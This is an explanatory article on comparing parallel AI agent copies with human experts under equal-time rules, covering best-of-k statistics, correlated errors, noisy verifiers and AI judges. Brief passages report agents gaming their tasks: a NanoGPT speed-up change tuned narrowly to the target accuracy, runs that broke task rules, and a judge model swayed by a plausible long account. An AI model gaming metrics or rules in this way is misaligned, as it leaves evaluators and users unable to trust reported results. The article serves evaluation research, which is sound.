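# Parallel AI copies and serial human time in equal-time comparisons

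## What it means to give a person and an AI the same eight hours

Researchers often measure an AI system by giving it and a skilled person the same task and the same amount of time. But "the same amount of time" has more than one meaning for an AI because, unlike an engineer, it can be run as twenty copies at once.

Suppose an engineer has eight hours to speed up a Python program that tests how trades would have turned out. The engineer must rewrite its slow parts as CUDA kernels, which are small programs for a graphics processor, keep everything working and aim for a thirtyfold speed-up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists a job like this among the tasks used at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

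The job can also go to an AI agent, meaning a language model with tools for writing and running code. The user can start one agent and collect the program eight hours later. The user can also start twenty agents from the same model, let them all work for eight hours, and keep the fastest program that still gives correct answers. Or the user can give each of the twenty agents 24 minutes, so that their working time adds up to eight hours.

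With the same engineer and the same model, how the eight hours are counted can decide who wins. Suppose one agent working for eight hours beats the engineer's program one time in ten. If twenty independent agents get eight hours each, at least one beats the engineer about 88% of the time, and timing the programs is enough to find it. If the twenty agents split eight hours, each gets 24 minutes, and perhaps none gets much further than reading the code.

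A *run* is one attempt at a task by one AI agent, from a fresh start to a final result. *Copies* are instances of the same AI model working at the same time. *Elapsed time* is clock time from start to finish, however many people or copies are working. *Serial time* is time spent on steps done one after another, each able to build on the last. For example, the engineer finds the slowest loop, rewrites it and measures again before learning which loop to work on next. An *agent-hour* is one copy running for one hour, and a *person-hour* is one person working for one hour.

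Twenty AI copies working in parallel for eight hours put in 160 agent-hours. An engineer working alone would need twenty eight-hour days to put in 160 person-hours, and on the last day could use what they had learned in the first nineteen. Each copy has at most eight hours of serial time, however many others run beside it, so none can draw on nineteen days of its own earlier work.

### Three matching rules

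A *matching rule* defines what an experiment holds equal between the human and AI sides. An experiment could match the engineer's eight hours in three main ways.

| Matching rule | AI side in the example | What is equal | What is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | One copy for up to eight hours | Number of workers, elapsed time allowed | Pace of work, compute, money |
| Many copies | Twenty copies for eight hours (160 agent-hours) | Elapsed time allowed | Number of copies, total agent-hours, compute, money, the way of choosing or combining results |
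| Equal totals | Eight agent-hours in all, for instance twenty copies for 24 minutes each | Total hours, or total compute or money | Number of copies, length of each run, elapsed time |

The best reason for the one-run rule is that it isolates the ability of one worker. If an agent writes the faster program in its only run, the program wasn't picked from twenty attempts, so the result reflects how well that agent plans, notices its mistakes and recovers from them. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests how well people and AI agents replicate AI research papers, made a similar comparison. It gave OpenAI's o1, a model long since superseded, 36 hours to work, graded its progress at five points and compared the scores with those of people over time. The model led early on, but people overtook it after 24 hours. However, three people attempted each paper and the best of their attempts served as the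 "expert" score, so the comparison was not quite one against one.

The many-copies rule suits someone with a deadline. If a firm needs the faster program by five o'clock and can afford twenty copies, it can have the work of twenty copies by then. Using more copies can raise a score substantially. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 automatically scored tasks. On one of them, a machine-learning task graded from 0 to 100, a single agent averaged 52.1, while the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1. Both results took 12 hours on the clock, but the first used 12 agent-hours and the second used 120, so a score obtained under this rule is hard to interpret without the number of copies.

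The equal-totals rule counts the hours worked by every copy. If 160 agent-hours yield a better program than eight person-hours, some of the difference may come from the twentyfold larger input. A comparison at equal totals shows what each side achieved with the same number of hours. Wang and colleagues apply this rule when comparing AI agents with each other, counting one agent working for 12 hours the same as two agents working for six hours each. If effort is counted in hours, a single agent that runs for the full eight hours satisfies both the one-run rule and the equal-totals rule.

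The comparison needs a unit, and hours are the simplest one. Compute is awkward because the engineer uses no *inference compute*, the computation an AI model uses to produce its output. Both sides may use *experiment compute*, the computation needed to run the programs a task calls for, which here means timing each new version. Money can cover hours and both kinds of compute. In a July note, METR (2026) argues for comparing people and agents by total spending, including experiments, because an AI laboratory has to choose whether to pay for human or AI labour.

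Matching a person and an AI by money instead of time can change the number of copies in the comparison. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent using the model Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. These averages cover all the tasks, including some that the agents failed. At those prices, one person's fee pays for about ten attempts by the agent, so an experimenter who matched the two sides by money could run ten copies against one person and still call the totals equal.

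### Why two people rarely pose the problem

When two engineers get eight hours each, all the measures agree, because each engineer has eight hours of elapsed time, up to eight hours of serial time and eight person-hours. An employer who wants 16 person-hours of work by the evening cannot copy the first engineer. The employer has to hire a second, whose training and knowledge of the program will differ, and the comparison then plainly involves a team.

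Two people can perform very differently on the same task. Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. Copies of one model have the same training, so if they also get the same instructions and tools, their results differ mainly by chance.

People's results also vary, and an experimenter can choose among them. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build and improve AI agents, two people worked independently on each task within a soft limit of four hours. The researchers compared each person's result with the average of three successful AI runs. The AI trailed the better of the two people on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead. Taking the better human result is also a form of selection, but it involves two different people, and choosing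 the best of twenty would require finding eighteen more.

Letting the person use an AI assistant also complicates the human side of the comparison. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that closely resembles the engineer's task, and its participants could use one too. They had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. This result compares people using two different AI models, so it doesn't show how either model would do against an unaided person.

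Even person-hours are hard to measure reliably when one person directs several agents at once. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged their measurements of time spent on each task unreliable for developers who worked this way.

### One run is not one human-equivalent

Comparing one agent with one engineer equalises the number of workers, but not how much each can do in an hour. On the tasks that both people and agents completed in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, the agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. At that ratio, an agent would finish an eight-hour job in about 56 minutes. METR says in the explanatory notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. An agent can often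 write code in one go that a person would revise repeatedly, and it has less to look up.

The AI's advantage depends on the work. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents on operating the components of computer interfaces. The fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as the human reference, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. In eight hours, an AI can therefore do far more than a person does in a working day, or only a fraction as much.

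An agent may also leave much of its time unused. It may stop because it has finished, because it has wrongly concluded that it has finished, or because it needs an answer from its user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped itself in ordinary use, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). Eight hours is therefore only an upper limit on how long the agent works. An engineer who has to write the fastest possible program will probably work all eight hours, while the agent may submit its version after one. If the user then fills the other seven hours with new attempts and keeps the best, the AI side still has only one copy working at any moment, but its result is the best of several runs.

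### Time horizon and running time

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is expressed in human working time, so a model with a time horizon of five hours does not necessarily work for five hours. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, mostly by timing them, and has the AI agent attempt each task in six independent runs. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is one half.

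Human time serves here as an uneven scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

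Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, illustrates the gap between a task's difficulty and an AI's running time. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code from about the same period, the median turn (one stretch of work before the agent stops) lasted around 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand exceeded about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions against comparing the two figures directly, because its records cover everyday use, in which users interrupt and the agent pauses for feedback, while METR's figure describes how long a task would take a person.

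In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors describes a model's time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" it can replace with a 50% success rate. The word "serial" excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or AI copies could divide the problems among themselves. Adding up the hours of a model's copies therefore doesn't lengthen its time horizon.

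Some of the recorded human times are time limits. According to a later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people had eight hours for each of six research-engineering tasks and were told to score as high as they could. The researchers recorded each task as eight hours long and set the success threshold using the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it. These people had access to AI tools, which may have raised the threshold.

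METR acknowledges in its July note that the time-horizon method does not fully specify how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), how much experiment compute or how much calendar time the person or the AI agent may use. This omission matters little if the agent stops improving long before its cost reaches the person's wage, but more if it is still improving at that point.

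## Best of k: what more copies add

Keeping the best result from twenty separate copies is *best-of-k* selection, where k is the number of independent runs. It needs a *verifier*, a test or scorer that identifies the best result, such as a timer for the engineer's program. The calculations below assume the verifier makes no mistakes, since a flawed one can lose much of the gain.

### Runs that pass or fail

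Suppose that one run succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each copy independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% with two copies, 52% with seven and 90% with 22. An extra copy matters only when all the others have failed, so each one adds less than the one before. The first adds 10 percentage points, the tenth 3.9 and the twentieth 1.4. If each copy has no chance of success, adding more doesn't help.

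Researchers call this chance *pass@k*. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, it got at least one right for 70.2% of them.

Nobody knows p exactly, so estimating pass@k takes some care. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and calculated the fraction of all possible sets of k samples that contained a success. If one run in a pool of ten succeeds, half of the possible sets of five include that run, so the estimate for five runs is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the formula gives only 41%. This shortcut is too low on average, because overestimating p raises the answer by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

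Three years later, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt, so a weaker model overtook a stronger one through repetition alone. *MLE-bench* (2024) applied the same measure to runs of up to 24 hours on past machine-learning competitions, with medals for results that would have placed well against the human entrants. GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of the competitions with one attempt and in 17.0% with six.

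These gains are large, but the formula would give far larger ones if p were the average success rate. With p at 15.9%, fewer than thirty attempts would solve 99% of the software issues. With p at 8.7%, six attempts would win medals in 42% of the competitions.

An average success rate hides the differences between tasks. Suppose a model solves one task 20% of the time and another task never, so that its average success rate is 10%. Twenty copies will solve only 49% of such tasks, rather than the 88% that the formula gives for a 10% success rate, because they will almost always solve the first task and never the second. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula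 predicts. The average success rate over all the problems approached 100% far more slowly, because a small share of them were very hard.

The 88% chance that at least one of twenty agents beats the engineer assumes that each has a 10% chance on that particular program. If the agent instead beats engineers on a tenth of all programs, and nearly always the same tenth, nineteen more copies add almost nothing.

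### Graded scores

One correct version of the engineer's program can be faster than another, so grading it only as right or wrong would miss a difference. For results like these, the counterpart of pass@k is the *expected best of k*, which is the highest of k scores, averaged over many repetitions of the k runs. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two measures are identical when every run scores either 0 or 1.

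An experimenter with n runs can estimate the expected best of k by averaging the best score from every possible set of k runs. Sorting the scores from lowest to highest avoids having to list the sets. The score in position i is the best of a set only if the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it. The number of ways to choose them is the binomial coefficient C(i − 1, k − 1), so each score gets the weight C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k). *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that this estimate is right on average if the runs are independent.

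Wang and colleagues, who ran the parallel agents described earlier, illustrate the method with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best of one run is the mean, 5.4. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, the best score is 9 in four, 7 in three, 5 in two and 4 in one, so the expected best of two is (36 + 21 + 10 + 4) / 10 = 7.1. The expected best is 8.0 for three runs, 8.6 for four and 9 for all five.

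If we compare average scores, a person who scores 6 on this task therefore beats a single run but loses to the better of two. A single run beats the person 40% of the time, and the better of two runs does so 70% of the time, even though the person and the model are the same in both comparisons.

The last figure, 9, is the least reliable of the five. Only one set contains all five runs, so the estimate is the highest score in the pool, which a single lucky run could have produced. Estimating what a sixth run would add requires an assumption about unobserved scores.

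### What the spread between runs is worth

Running more copies of a model raises the expected best score if and only if scores vary from run to run, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves. The size of the increase depends on how widely the scores vary.

A simple model makes this precise. Assume that the scores of independent runs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score is then μ plus σ times a draw from the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score comes from the highest draw, so the expected best of N runs is

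μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected highest of N standard draws. It is zero for one run and grows ever more slowly after that, roughly in line with the square root of 2 ln N, though that approximation is always somewhat too high. The table combines the values of a_N that Wang and colleagues calculated with two invented models, a steady one with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, and an erratic one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10.

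| Runs | a_N | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 | 75.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 75.5 | 87.5 |

The steady model scores ten points higher than the erratic model in a single run, but ten points lower when we compare each model's best of a hundred runs. On average, a person who scores 74 beats a single copy of either model, but the best of eight copies of the erratic model beats that person. The steady model needs about 27 copies to do the same, even though its mean is much closer to 74.

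The number of copies needed to match a person depends on the person's lead over the model's average, measured in standard deviations of the model's scores. If the model's scores are normally distributed, four copies make up a lead of one standard deviation, about 27 make up two, and more than 400 are needed for three. A handful of copies can therefore beat someone modestly ahead of a model whose scores vary widely, but no number that an experimenter is likely to run will overtake someone far ahead of a consistent model.

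Real models differ a good deal in this respect. On the machine-learning task described earlier, which asks for a program that classifies the nodes of a network, the best of ten agents beat the average agent by 17 points. Those agents used a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. On the same task, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 83.0 points with one run and gained only 1.6 from taking the best of five. Consistency also varies among models from one company. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that build and update web applications, ran its full set of applications three times with each closed model. The overall grade of Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs, against about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. However, three runs give only a rough estimate, and an average over 32 applications can stay steady while the results on single applications vary.

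Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured the spread on a single task much more thoroughly. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the program by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six combinations of agent program and model 52 times under fixed settings. The typical standard deviation across identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages.

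Those figures allow a small test of the normal model. For three runs a_N is about 0.85, which gives a predicted gain of 0.009 from keeping the best of three. The measured gain was 0.0081, after the researchers had removed runs that broke the task's rules. They picked the winner on one set of flights and scored it on another, so the gain should fall somewhat short of the prediction. Switching to a larger model from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091, so two extra attempts helped nearly as much on this task.

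Much of this variation begins early in a run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on software issues and compared repeated attempts at the same issue token by token. The attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies. Users can also add variation by raising the *temperature*, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. The higher setting makes a typical answer worse but the set of answers more varied, so tuning a model for single runs does not tune it for many copies.

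### A hundred runs on each of twelve tasks

Wang and colleagues ran the most extensive test of best-of-k on long tasks, with about 100 independent agents on each of 12 tasks ranging from geophysics to writing fast code for graphics processors. All the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and the time limit was 12 hours for every task except one security task, which had six. No people took part, so the results show how much extra copies raise one model's score but not whether those copies would beat an expert.

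The gains were substantial and came mostly from the first 20 copies. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement seen in going from one agent to about 100, and 50 agents achieved 81% to 100%. On a 12-hour task, the last 50 agents used 600 agent-hours and added at most a fifth of the improvement.

The normal model predicts a similar slowdown. In this model, the mean and standard deviation don't affect these percentages, so every task should reach 74% of the full gain at 20 agents and about 90% at 50. The measured ranges extend above and below those figures, so the model matches the general shape but not the differences between tasks.

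Those differences are plain in the scores themselves. The last column below applies the normal model to each task's mean and standard deviation.

| Task | Mean of one run | Standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 100, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification (0–100) | 52.1 | 11.8 | 69.1 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Browser Exploit (0–16) | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.98 | 6.00 | 5.63 |
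| Carleson Formalization (0–100) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 14.8 |
| Ad Placement Optimization (0–100) | 62.0 | 17.9 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 106.9 |
| MoE Load Balance (0–1) | 0.566 | 0.146 | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.932 |
| KDA Chunk Forward (calls per millisecond) | 7.27 | 3.27 | 11.21 | 11.83 | 15.5 |

On Graph Node Classification, the network task mentioned above, the prediction is almost exact. On Ad Placement Optimization, a puzzle about fitting rectangles onto a grid, the predicted score is impossible because it exceeds the maximum of 100. Most agents did fairly well on this task, but some failed badly, which widened the standard deviation. The normal model assumes scores are spread symmetrically, so it predicted runs equally far above the average, and there were none. Extra copies on this task mainly reduced the risk of having only failed runs, and ten copies are plenty for that.

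The normal model fails in a different way on KDA Chunk Forward, a task to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The agents' scores cluster just below 12, apparently near an upper limit, so the best of a hundred agents scores barely higher than the best of ten. On nine of the 12 tasks, the normal model predicts a higher score than any agent reached.

The model can also underestimate the best score. In Carleson Formalization, agents fill gaps in a computer-checked mathematical proof, and most fill very few. A bell curve with that task's mean and standard deviation would put about a fifth of the runs below zero, which is impossible. A few real runs score much higher than the rest, which raises the best of a hundred to 19.0, while the model predicts 14.8.

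The value of more copies depends on the upper end of the score distribution, and the standard deviation is a good guide to that end only when scores spread evenly on both sides. Three runs are too few to show whether a system occasionally does brilliantly or occasionally fails, so they give little basis for guessing what a hundred copies would do.

Results can also saturate while much of a task remains unsolved. The best of a hundred agents on Carleson Formalization still left 81% of the gaps open. More independent copies would keep finding slightly better results, but each starts from scratch and can't use what the others have learned.

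### When copies make the same mistake

All copies of a model have the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. The copies therefore tend to do well on the same tasks and make mistakes in the same places.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two agents running the same model often failed on the same requests. The agents used the small model Mistral Small 24B to handle simulated retail and financial requests, such as refunds and transaction checks. One agent failed on 39.4% of the requests and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6%, but both failed on 36.3%. One agent passed its work to the other in that experiment, which could spread errors. In a version where the agents never saw each other's output, though, both still failed in about 84% of the cases where either did. The experiments used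 a low temperature and short answers, which leave little room for variety, so agents that work for hours may well fail together less often.

Such overlap reduces what a second copy adds. Suppose that a model solves half of 100 tasks on average. If it has an even chance on every task, two independent copies will solve an average of 75 between them. Now suppose that it always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves another 40 and has an even chance on the remaining 20. One copy still solves 50 on average, but two solve an average of only 55, and no number of copies can solve more than 60. The *correlation* between two copies' results, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree, is 0.8 in this example. The second copy's contribution falls by the same proportion, 80%, from 25 tasks to 5.

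For graded scores, the normal model can include correlation by splitting each run's deviation from the mean into a part that all copies share and a part of its own. This standard construction, which *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) also uses, gives the shared part the weight √ρ and the run's own part the weight √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. The shared part moves all the copies up or down together, so picking the best of them gains nothing from it. The expected best becomes

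μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × a_N

If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten independent copies scores 65.4 on average. That average falls to 60.9 if the copies' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and to 54.9 if the correlation is 0.9.

Correlations that high do occur. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the answers instead of keeping the best. Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging even more, and thirty answers carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. In the formula above, the same correlation would leave best-of-k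 with about 31% of its usual gain.

In the study, the copies' answers to any one question scattered independently around the model's typical answer, which all the copies shared and which was often badly wrong. The correlation appears only when many questions are taken together, and it comes from the same differences between tasks that make an average success rate misleading.

The discount for correlation applies when someone has measured success rates or spreads over a whole collection of tasks and wants to know what more copies would add. Wang and colleagues measured the spread between runs on each task separately, so errors shared by all the copies are already part of that task's mean, and reducing the gain again for correlation would count them twice. Copies can also depend on each other within a single task, for instance if they share an unclear prompt or run on a service that is malfunctioning.

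Mixing models helps somewhat. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation fell from 0.906 for two answers from one model to 0.591 for answers from two different models. That is still far from independence, but people's errors aren't independent either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents that used a range of models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification,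 which a second engineer is as likely to get wrong as a second copy.

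## Choosing among the copies' results

Best-of-k helps only if someone can recognise the best result. A user who picks at random from twenty programs pays for twenty runs and gets the quality of an average one. The four main ways to choose better are an exact automatic check, a noisy score, an AI judge, and a person who reads every result.

Computer proof checking comes closest to an exact check. A proof checker gives the same result every time and anyone can run it, so a user with a hundred attempted proofs can find a valid one with almost no effort. The check is weaker for the engineer's program from the earlier example. The user can run the old and new versions on the same trades and compare the answers, but this can miss errors that appear only on other trades. The user can measure the program's speed with a timer, but the score is noisy because readings vary between measurements.

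Some scores can be achieved only because an evaluator has the answers. Brown and colleagues, for example, counted a software issue as solved if at least one of 250 attempts passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Those tests come from the developers' repair of the fault. Someone with an unrepaired fault rarely has them, and could have a correct repair among 250 attempts without knowing which one it is. The medals in *MLE-bench* have the same problem. With six attempts, the agent gets credit for whichever one scored best on hidden data, while people in such competitions generally choose their final entries before seeing those scores. A user can get the full pass@k only with a verifier as good as the evaluator's.

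### Why the highest reading is too high

Suppose twenty copies write programs that all run exactly 30 times as fast as the original, and each timing has a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. If the user times each program once and keeps the one with the highest reading, the choice depends entirely on luck. The highest of twenty such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the winning reading averages 30 + 2 × 1.87 = 33.7. An engineer whose program is truly 32 times as fast would usually lose to that reading.

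In practice, the programs' true speed-ups also differ. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 2, and the timing error again has a standard deviation of 2. The variances add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the readings have a standard deviation of 2.83. Half of the variance comes from real differences, so half of the apparent gain from picking the highest reading is real.

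| Copies | Equal programs: highest reading (true value 30) | Differing programs: highest reading | Differing programs: true speed-up of the one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 30.8 |
| 10 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 32.2 |
| 20 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 32.6 |
| 100 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 33.5 |

More copies still lead to a better choice when the programs differ, but the overstatement grows too, from 0.8 with two copies to 3.5 with a hundred.

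If the user times each program four times and averages the results, the error is half that of a single timing. This raises the true speed-up of the chosen program from twenty to 33.3, while perfect selection would give 33.7. The user can also time the chosen program again and report only the new reading, which is right on average because its error had no influence on the choice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a second set of flights for the same purpose. A new reading corrects the reported score but can't recover a better program the user has already rejected.

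### METR's re-checks of the NanoGPT speed-ups

METR found this kind of overstatement in July 2026. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. METR had agents built on six models try to beat the March record of 85.56 seconds to estimate the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve equal improvement. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days.

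A single long run can involve just as much selection as a competition among parallel copies, though no copies competed here. The agent using GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training program. Chance affects both how long a version takes and whether it reaches the target, so some versions looked better than they were. METR had told the agents to confirm promising versions with eight training runs. Afterwards, METR tested every apparent improvement more than 40 times, which cuts the random error by more than half compared with eight runs.

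The agents' best recorded scores overstated their progress. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Opus 4.8 kept an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%.

METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review these two models' changes. The maintainer considered about 70% of them *mergeable*, or good enough to adopt in the shared program. The mergeable changes accounted for roughly 60% of the speed-up for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5, which leaves gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. For example, the maintainer rejected a change that stopped updating part of the network once the network had almost reached the target accuracy. The change did save time, so re-timing would not have ruled it out, but it was too closely fitted to that exact target to be useful elsewhere.

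Later models did better. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance in a constrained version of the speedrun, which METR (2026) had also used to test Mythos 5.1. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly improving in the abilities that matter for AI research, but that those abilities are becoming harder to measure.

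Prime Intellect, which sells computing power, compared models on a related contest in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The contest is to improve the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. In their best validated results, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and Fable 5 closed 82%. Validation guards against lucky measurements, but each figure still comes from the best of a model's several runs, and Fable 5's run lasted 8.7 days while GPT-5.5's lasted 1.1. After 24 hours of the same runs, GPT-5.5 had closed 8% of the gap, Opus 4.8 16% and Fable 5 41%.

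### AI judges

Many tasks have no timer or test. If an agent has edited a spreadsheet, for example, the user has to look at it to see whether the agent did what was asked. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge instead, on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. One model uses the screenshots from each run to summarize what changed. Another reads all the summaries together and picks a run.

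A single GPT-5 run succeeded on 62.6% of the tasks on average, and the judge raised this to 69.9% by choosing among ten runs. The results for sets of four runs show that perfect selection would have achieved more.

| Four runs | Chosen by the judge | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|
| Four from GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Two from GPT-5, two from Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| One each from GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 68.4% | 80.5% |

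When choosing among four GPT-5 runs, the judge achieved only about a third of the possible gain over a single run. The most varied set of runs contained a success most often, but the judge did worse with it than with the set from GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 alone.

The best overall result on OSWorld was 72.6%, achieved by having a judge choose among ten runs, five each of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe this as surpassing human performance of 72.36%, but the difference is less than one task out of 361. A single GPT-5 run scored almost ten points lower.

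On the 159 tasks where the ten GPT-5 runs included both successes and failures, the judge picked a success 78.4% of the time, according to OSWorld's automatic scripts. After inspecting the apparent mistakes by hand, the researchers raised this figure to 92.8%, because the scripts accept only one predefined solution and had marked some correct runs as failures. In most of the remaining mistakes, the judge misread the screen, for example by overlooking a minus sign. In a few others, it preferred a run with a long, plausible account to one that had done the work in a single step.

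The way a judge compares runs also matters. An alternative judge scored each run separately from 1 to 5 and kept the highest, breaking ties at random. With ten runs of GPT-5 Mini it reached 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% for a single run. It did slightly better with four runs than with ten. The judge that compared all the runs together reached 60.2%.

A strong judge can also improve a weak model's results. Agents using the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B succeeded 33.3% of the time. Selecting among ten runs raised this to 40.9% when the same model judged them and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did. Reporting 51.5% as the small model's score leaves out the contribution of a much stronger model.

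Judging also takes time, which counts when both sides have the same amount of time. The median run took 626 seconds, writing the accounts took 265 seconds, and choosing among ten runs took 54 seconds. Selection added about five minutes to a ten-minute run, though a system could save some of that time by writing the accounts while the agents work.

These agents used models from 2025. Newer models may judge better, but judgement still lags behind coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in METR's November tests were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

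### When a verifier accepts wrong results

Repeating a measurement reduces random error, but repeating a test won't catch a mistake that the test can't detect. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of producing a correct result that passes the test and a 5% chance of producing a wrong one that also passes. The chance that at least one result passes is 15% with one copy and 96% with twenty. In both cases, a user who accepts a passing result is wrong a third of the time. In general, if c is the chance of a correct pass and w the chance of a wrong pass, accuracy among accepted results is c / (c + w), regardless of the number of copies.

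Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limits accuracy no matter how much compute is used. They tested it on two sets of short programming problems, including the one Chen and colleagues had used for Codex, whose tests cover only some possible errors. Weaker models more often passed the tests with wrong programs, so no number of attempts would let them match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

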